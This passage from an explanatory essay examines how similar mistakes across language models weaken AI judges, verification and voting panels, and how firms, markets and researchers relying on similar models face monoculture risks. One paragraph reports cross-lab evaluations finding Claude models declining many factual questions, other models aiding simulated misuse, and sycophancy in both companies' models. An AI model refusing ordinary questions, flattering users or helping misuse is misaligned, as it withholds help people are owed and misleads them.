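Here *a1* and *a2* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If both are 0.8 and every question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a similarity of 0.28. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. Tempting wrong options raise the score because the expected agreement, like Kim and colleagues' random baseline, does not account for them.

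Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, much of it because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). So preventing models from grading their own answers doesn't remove the bias.

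Differences between models were useful when one was trained on another's answers. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned student models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from smaller supervisors, on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%. Students tended to gain more when their mistakes were less like their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Students also learned some things from the supervisors' answers that students trained on the true answers did not. On questions that a supervisor got right and a student trained on the true answers got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's answers got 42.2% right.

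The team also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger in models that had undergone instruction tuning, a form of post-training, which is some evidence against Sutskever's view that models start to differ in post-training.

All three experiments measured similarity on tasks with fixed choices, and mostly used open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than today's best. They also don't establish that similarity causes the bias or limits the gains. As Goel and colleagues point out, testing this would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

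### Checking another model's work

A biased judge may still check work better than the model that produced it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models mark solutions as correct or incorrect on nine benchmarks, then measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set. For example, if 60% of all solutions and 75% of accepted solutions are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. For recent reasoning models, gains were largest when the solver and checker came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and minimal when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic. The study counts Alibaba's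 Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so models from different families can still come from the same lab.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself, even after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

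*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may come as much from GPT-5.4's skill at finding errors as from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Song could not fully verify the records of the Claude reviews, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

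A checker's ability matters in mathematics too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's solutions to hard, open-ended problems. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct, so coming from a different lab helped it little as a checker. All three models were better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, than errors by the other two. Gemini had more trouble spotting its own errors than those of the other models, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's.

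### When panels of different models help

The best evidence in favour of mixed panels comes from Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*. The panel members never grade anything. They solve the problem themselves:

1. One model, Qwen3-235B, writes twelve solutions to each problem.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve it once, without seeing those solutions or one another's.
3. The method selects the solution whose final answer has the most support from the panel.

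Liu compared this with taking the most common answer among the twelve solutions, and with having Qwen score its own solutions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Most common answer | Qwen's own scores | Mixed panel | At least one of the twelve is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
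| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME, the panel found a correct solution whenever one was available. On GPQA, it beat the most common answer, but by too little to be statistically significant. A repeat with solutions from DeepSeek showed a clearer gain of 6.6 points.

The outside models might be better than Qwen, so Liu also compared mixed panels with panels of the same size made by sampling each of the same models repeatedly, which kept the members' average accuracy the same. Mixing still added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but almost nothing on AIME 2025 or GPQA. The error correlation averaged 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models in the Qwen family and 0.47 between models from different families.

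A correlation of 0.47 is higher than the one Kohli found. By the formula above, Liu's four models are worth only 1.7 votes, compared with 1.3 for four samples of one model. But the formula only accounts for whether answers are wrong, not whether the wrong answers match, which also affects the result of a vote.

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model can miss a case, drop a sign or misread a condition, and these mistakes tend to lead to different numbers. If two of four models give the right answer, 204, and the others answer 198 and 73, the right answer wins with only half the votes. The judges in Kohli's tests had two or three labels to choose from, and when there are only two, judges who get the same item wrong all choose the same label.

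On science questions, models more often go wrong together because they apply the same convention or textbook assumption. Liu calls the share of problems on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. No method based on agreement can detect these errors. In its simplest form, for a panel of *M* models,

```
floor = s^M × P(all M are wrong)
```

where *s* is the probability that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. Suppose all four models are wrong on 20% of problems. If *s* is 0.3, as it might be when mistakes scatter, the floor is under 0.2%. If *s* is 0.9, because of a common misconception, it is 13%.

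Liu measured a floor of zero on AIME, 0.4% on MATH-500 (another set of competition problems), 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten fixed options. Mathematics mostly had lower floors than science, though the floor on OlympiadBench was 4.0%. These percentages are of all problems, and the risk is greater for someone who trusts only unanimous answers. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 77% on GPQA.

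Six GPQA problems made up that benchmark's floor. Two were grading mistakes. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key has it per gram, which is arguably not a scientific error. But in a problem about a particle accelerator, they all made the same assumption and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found similar overlap in a small test. On 14 of 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their preferences for certain answer letters alone would have produced about five matches.

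Besides using different tasks, Kohli and Liu compared their panels with different things. Kohli compared a panel with its best member, while Liu compared one with a single model sampled repeatedly. A panel can easily lose the first comparison and win the second. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. On a set of programming problems, Liu's panel scored 90.9% and its best member 93.3%. But identifying the best member requires marked answers from the same task. Someone who has them should probably use the best model. Otherwise, a mixed panel is safer, at least when there are many ways to be wrong.

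### Law and code

A test on Colombian law fits this account. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, which was higher than 11 of the 15 models but lower than the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. Two models scored under 60%, so a panel without the weaker models might have done better. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

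The idea of voting in software is much older than language models. Engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes have separate teams write the same program, then choose each output by a vote among the versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that programs written by different people also fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with twelve models and 224 contest problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Mixed sets of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five versions from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even the most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, was less reliable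 than GPT-OSS alone (0.97 versus 0.98).

Stronger models made less similar errors in this study, whereas Goel and colleagues found the opposite. Weak models shared simple mistakes that stronger ones avoided. On one problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a slow method, and four models had written 209 of them. On a multiple-choice exam, by contrast, the questions that strong models still miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong option. Errors may therefore not always converge as models improve.

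### Cross-lab evaluations and formal proofs

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of each other's models, each using its own safety tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or its own models to help with simulated misuse, and it found some sycophancy in models from both companies.

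An exercise like this is more independent than having a rival's model grade some answers, because it brings in another company's staff, test scenarios and ideas of what could go wrong. But Anthropic ran many of its tests with a Claude model as the auditor, and the tests could not reveal a problem that neither company had thought of.

Some checks don't need a second model's judgement. One can run a program on inputs whose correct output is known, as Nogueira and colleagues did with solutions written by people. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the code looks, but the tests cover only the inputs someone included. If a model misreads the task and writes both the program and the tests, a wrong program can pass.

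Formal verification can catch errors that models share. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. If two models with identical blind spots wrote and approved a proof with an invalid step, the kernel would still reject it. This method works for mathematics and for software whose requirements someone has written in formal terms, but not for a medical opinion or a business plan.

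The kernel also can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula with subtraction may not mean what a mathematician would expect. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. A person can often do this, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. But if a second model does it instead and misreads the question in the same way as the first, it will miss the error.

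## What happens when firms, markets and researchers rely on similar models?

Many firms use similar models for the same kind of decision, and each acts on the answer it gets, often without anyone comparing the models' answers. This is called a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. A common worry is that one flaw would affect every firm at once, as a single disease can destroy such a crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can lead to worse decisions even when the shared model works as it should.

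### Two firms and one algorithm

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. One applicant is outstanding and worth 10 to whichever firm hires them, while the others are worth 0. Each firm has its own way of ranking applicants, which puts the outstanding one first 60% of the time and otherwise too low for that firm to hire them. The two firms' mistakes are independent. A vendor offers an algorithm that ranks the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time, but it gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

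| | Average value to firm A | Average value to firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own methods | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 5.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Both use the algorithm | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If B uses its own method, adopting the algorithm raises A's payoff from 4.2 to 5.6, and if B uses the algorithm, it raises A's payoff from 3.6 to 4.0. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with 4.0 each, when they would have had 4.2 each if neither had. The outstanding applicant is also more likely to go unhired. With separate methods, each firm has a 40% chance of missing them, so both do 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The shared algorithm misses them 20% of the time, and then neither firm hires them.

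The loss occurs only if the algorithm is moderately better than the firms' own methods. If it found the outstanding applicant less than 75% of the time, a firm whose rival used it would do better with its own method. If it found that applicant more than 84% of the time, both firms would be better off using it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a more general result. They also assume two firms that hire one person each in random order, and applicants who accept any offer. The firms know how accurate each method is, and their own rankings are independent and equally accurate. The theorem needs two further conditions:

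- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either list is better, on average, than the second applicant on that list.
- The firm that hires second gets a better applicant, on average, if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

The first condition implies that the firm hiring second does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on the list its rival has just used. When both conditions hold, however good the firms' own methods are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both will choose and that leaves both worse off than if they had kept their own methods. To prove this, Kleinberg and Raghavan raise the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own method. By the second condition, that firm would do better if both firms used their own methods. A slightly more accurate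 algorithm is then the better choice for each firm, but both are still worse off when they both use it.

The conditions hold for some but not all standard models of ranking errors. In one model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In an example with 15 applicants, a firm did better by sharing its rival's algorithm than by using an independent ranking of the same accuracy. The losses from sharing can also be small. In one example with three applicants, sharing lowered the firms' total by about 4%, and in an example with three firms, each got 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan could also construct cases where the total turns negative, since a bad hire may cost a firm more than they produce.

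Later work mostly suggests that the losses are limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a bound on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest whenever firms can choose rationally whether to adopt the shared technology. It also points out that a shared algorithm could average many separate estimates of each applicant. In its simulations, each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average of ten independent estimates would have an error of about 0.16. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.39, like those of the AI judges Kohli tested, the average would have an error of at least 0.31, however many estimates it included.

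### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Even if firms hire well on average, some applicants may be rejected everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls this outcome homogenization and proposes that firms whose systems share components, such as training data, will tend to reject the same people. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect, usually more strongly for individuals than for social groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large pretrained model that developers adapt to particular tasks), because how developers adapted the model also made a large difference.

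Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms use language models to screen applicants. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, all firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Five or six firms choosing independently at random would leave about the same share without an interview.

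If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, so using different models still helps a lot. Slightly more applicants got no interview when firms used only the latest models, or only models from one company, than when the models were chosen at random.

Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, and good recruiters would agree about them too. Kim and colleagues therefore rated 450 résumé-job pairs themselves and compared their ratings with the models'. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, and the correlation between these differences was around 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. That probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because if a person rated a résumé too harshly, both models would appear too generous.

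The simulation also lets firms interview the same people without limit. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) argue that this matters because firms have a fixed number of jobs and will keep making offers until they fill them. A monoculture then changes who gets hired much more than how many people do. Suppose two firms have one job each, and each applicant is equally likely to prefer either firm. If the firms rank many applicants independently, they will probably make offers to two different people, each of whom has a 50% chance of getting the firm they prefer. If the firms share a ranking, both make an offer to the same person, who picks the firm they prefer. The other job goes to the next person on the list, who has a 50% chance of preferring that firm. On average, the two people hired have a 75% chance of getting the firm they prefer.

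Kim and colleagues tested this in markets with 60 applicants and 30 single-job firms. As Peng and Garg predicted, the applicants who found jobs got the ones they liked best when all firms used one model. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. When firms chose at random, an applicant who applied to all 30 was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm, but only about twice as likely when all firms used one model.

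Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but firms gained more from their greater accuracy than they lost from the reduced variety.

Bommasani and colleagues' concern remains despite both results. The average counts only applicants who found a job, and a person whom every model underrates doesn't benefit when other people have a better choice of employer.

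### Mispricing and correlated trades

In finance, one firm's decisions also change the risks that others face. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) monitors risks to the whole financial system. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that if many lenders rely on the same open-source components or data, an unnoticed error could lead them all to underestimate the same risk. The FPC compares this to the 2008 crisis, when collective mispricing helped to fuel a debt bubble. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of using a model that badly underestimates defaults on some type of loan. If their models are independent, the chance that at least five banks make this mistake is less than 1 in 10,000. If they share one model, there is a 5% chance that all ten make it. The average number of banks in trouble is the same in both cases, but the economy can cope much more easily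 with one bank cutting its lending than with ten.

Similar models could also lead investors to hold the same assets and sell them at the same time. The sales push prices down, which forces investors who bought with borrowed money to sell too, and prices fall further. The FPC thought firms might trade alike because they used the same few models or datasets, or because their separately built models converged on similar designs. It also said AI could make markets more stable, because better risk management could leave fewer investors unprepared for a fall in prices and more customised investments could make their portfolios less alike.

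The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in 2024 about market correlation from shared AI models, Investment Executive reported. In an October 2025 report, the FSB again listed market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers as separate vulnerabilities. It also looked closely at how authorities can monitor reliance on a few suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

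Dependence on suppliers and similarity of behaviour need different remedies. If many banks run their customer services on one company's model, an outage there could stop all of them from making urgent payments, even if the model never gives a wrong answer. A contract with a second supplier protects against an outage, but much less against a shared misjudgement, because the second company's model may make the same mistake. Two banks could also use the same supplier's computers to run models that behave quite differently.

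According to the Bank of England, most of this is still a future risk. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reported little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core lending, insurance or trading decisions. One main reason was that firms considered such systems too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that advances in AI were making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers.

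Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited. In an October survey of financial firms, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

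### Do AI traders herd?

In April 2026, the Bank of England said it would test for herding that could worsen selloffs during market stress (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). It is also a partner in Project Logos, which will put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. BIS (2026), the international body for central banks, says it is launching the project partly because shared AI infrastructure could make financial decisions more alike.

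Two Federal Reserve economists have already run a smaller test. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment from 2009 in which 32 finance professionals traded a single asset. They replaced the professionals with four models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The trading worked like this:

1. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50.
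2. Each trader sees the past trades and says whether to buy, sell or do nothing after a good private signal, and again after a bad one. The signals are right 70% of the time.
3. One trader is chosen to act, and the price adjusts to the trade.

In a second version, there is only a 15% chance that news has changed the asset's value from 50. Traders who receive a signal know that something has happened, but the market maker who sets the price doesn't. The price therefore moves too slowly, and following the crowd can be profitable.

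| Share of decisions | People | Models (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| News certain: followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| News certain: herded | 4.9% | 0% |
| News uncertain: followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| News uncertain: herded | 6.2% | 0% |

Herding here means making the same trade as the majority regardless of one's own signal. The models never herded, even when they should have. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal, valuing the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Taking the other trades into account would have given values of 96 and 83, so buying was right in both cases. When Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on optimal decisions, they herded in 47% of decisions. A bank that tunes its models for profit may therefore get more herding than the main results suggest.

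Models that herd less may still not act independently. When the news was uncertain, three of the four models followed their own signal every time, so those three would have made the same trade if they had received the same signal. The experiment gave traders separate signals, but models in a real market may all read the same announcement. Hansen and Lee say they don't focus on the effects of many firms using one model.

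They also found a mistake that models could easily share. When a green signal meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed the signal in 98.5% of decisions. When the colours were swapped, they followed it in only 50.8%, and in 25% they traded the wrong way on both signals. The usual meanings of red and green appear throughout the text that every lab trains on.

Simulated markets give mixed evidence on how language-model traders affect prices. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as more language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. This held for all three model families. Correlated trading helped because the models could tell when the price was wrong. If they shared a wrong estimate of the value, the same trades would push the price away from the true value. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes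 that markets with language-model traders can behave in so many ways that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form, and that models trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. Such a market should combine what different traders know, but the agents tended to fail together on the hard questions. The paper attributes this to preference optimisation, a form of post-training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In this case, post-training made the agents more alike, although Sutskever expected models to diverge at that stage. The main tests used a single small Llama model, so they don't show how much mixing models from different labs would help.

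### The variety of research

Variety is especially valuable in research, because one success can make up for many failures. Suppose there are ten approaches to a problem, each with a 20% chance of working. If ten teams each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, compared with 20% if they all try the same one.

The largest study of AI and the range of research is by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, who published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* in Nature in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, measured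 by how widely the papers spread in a numerical representation of their content. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less.

The papers go back to 1980, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so most of the period is about older kinds of machine learning. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards established problems with plenty of data, which could happen even if every scientist used a different model. The scientists who adopted AI may also have already differed from the rest. The study is good evidence that a tool can help individual careers while research as a whole narrows, but little evidence about whether similar language models are a cause.

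In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that expert reviewers rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. But when the system generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. A reviewer who sees one idea at a time can't notice the repetition, and if a thousand research groups each asked the same model for a new direction, they would get many of the same suggestions.

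Asking models from several labs would help only if their ideas overlap less than ideas from a single model. In a 2025 study, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. Different models' answers were much more alike than different people's. These tasks are far simpler than planning research, but the study includes the human comparison that the work on metaphors about time lacked.

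Researchers do have a reason to avoid the obvious suggestion, since they get little credit for an idea that others have already published. In 2024, Manish Raghavan analysed this kind of competition using a game that rewards players both for being right and for being different from the others. A player can do better with a noisier model, or one that its rivals don't use, than with the most accurate model available. Sutskever expected competition between AI agents to have a similar effect. The firms in the hiring example also did better when their rival used a different method, but the gain in accuracy was large enough that both chose the same algorithm anyway.
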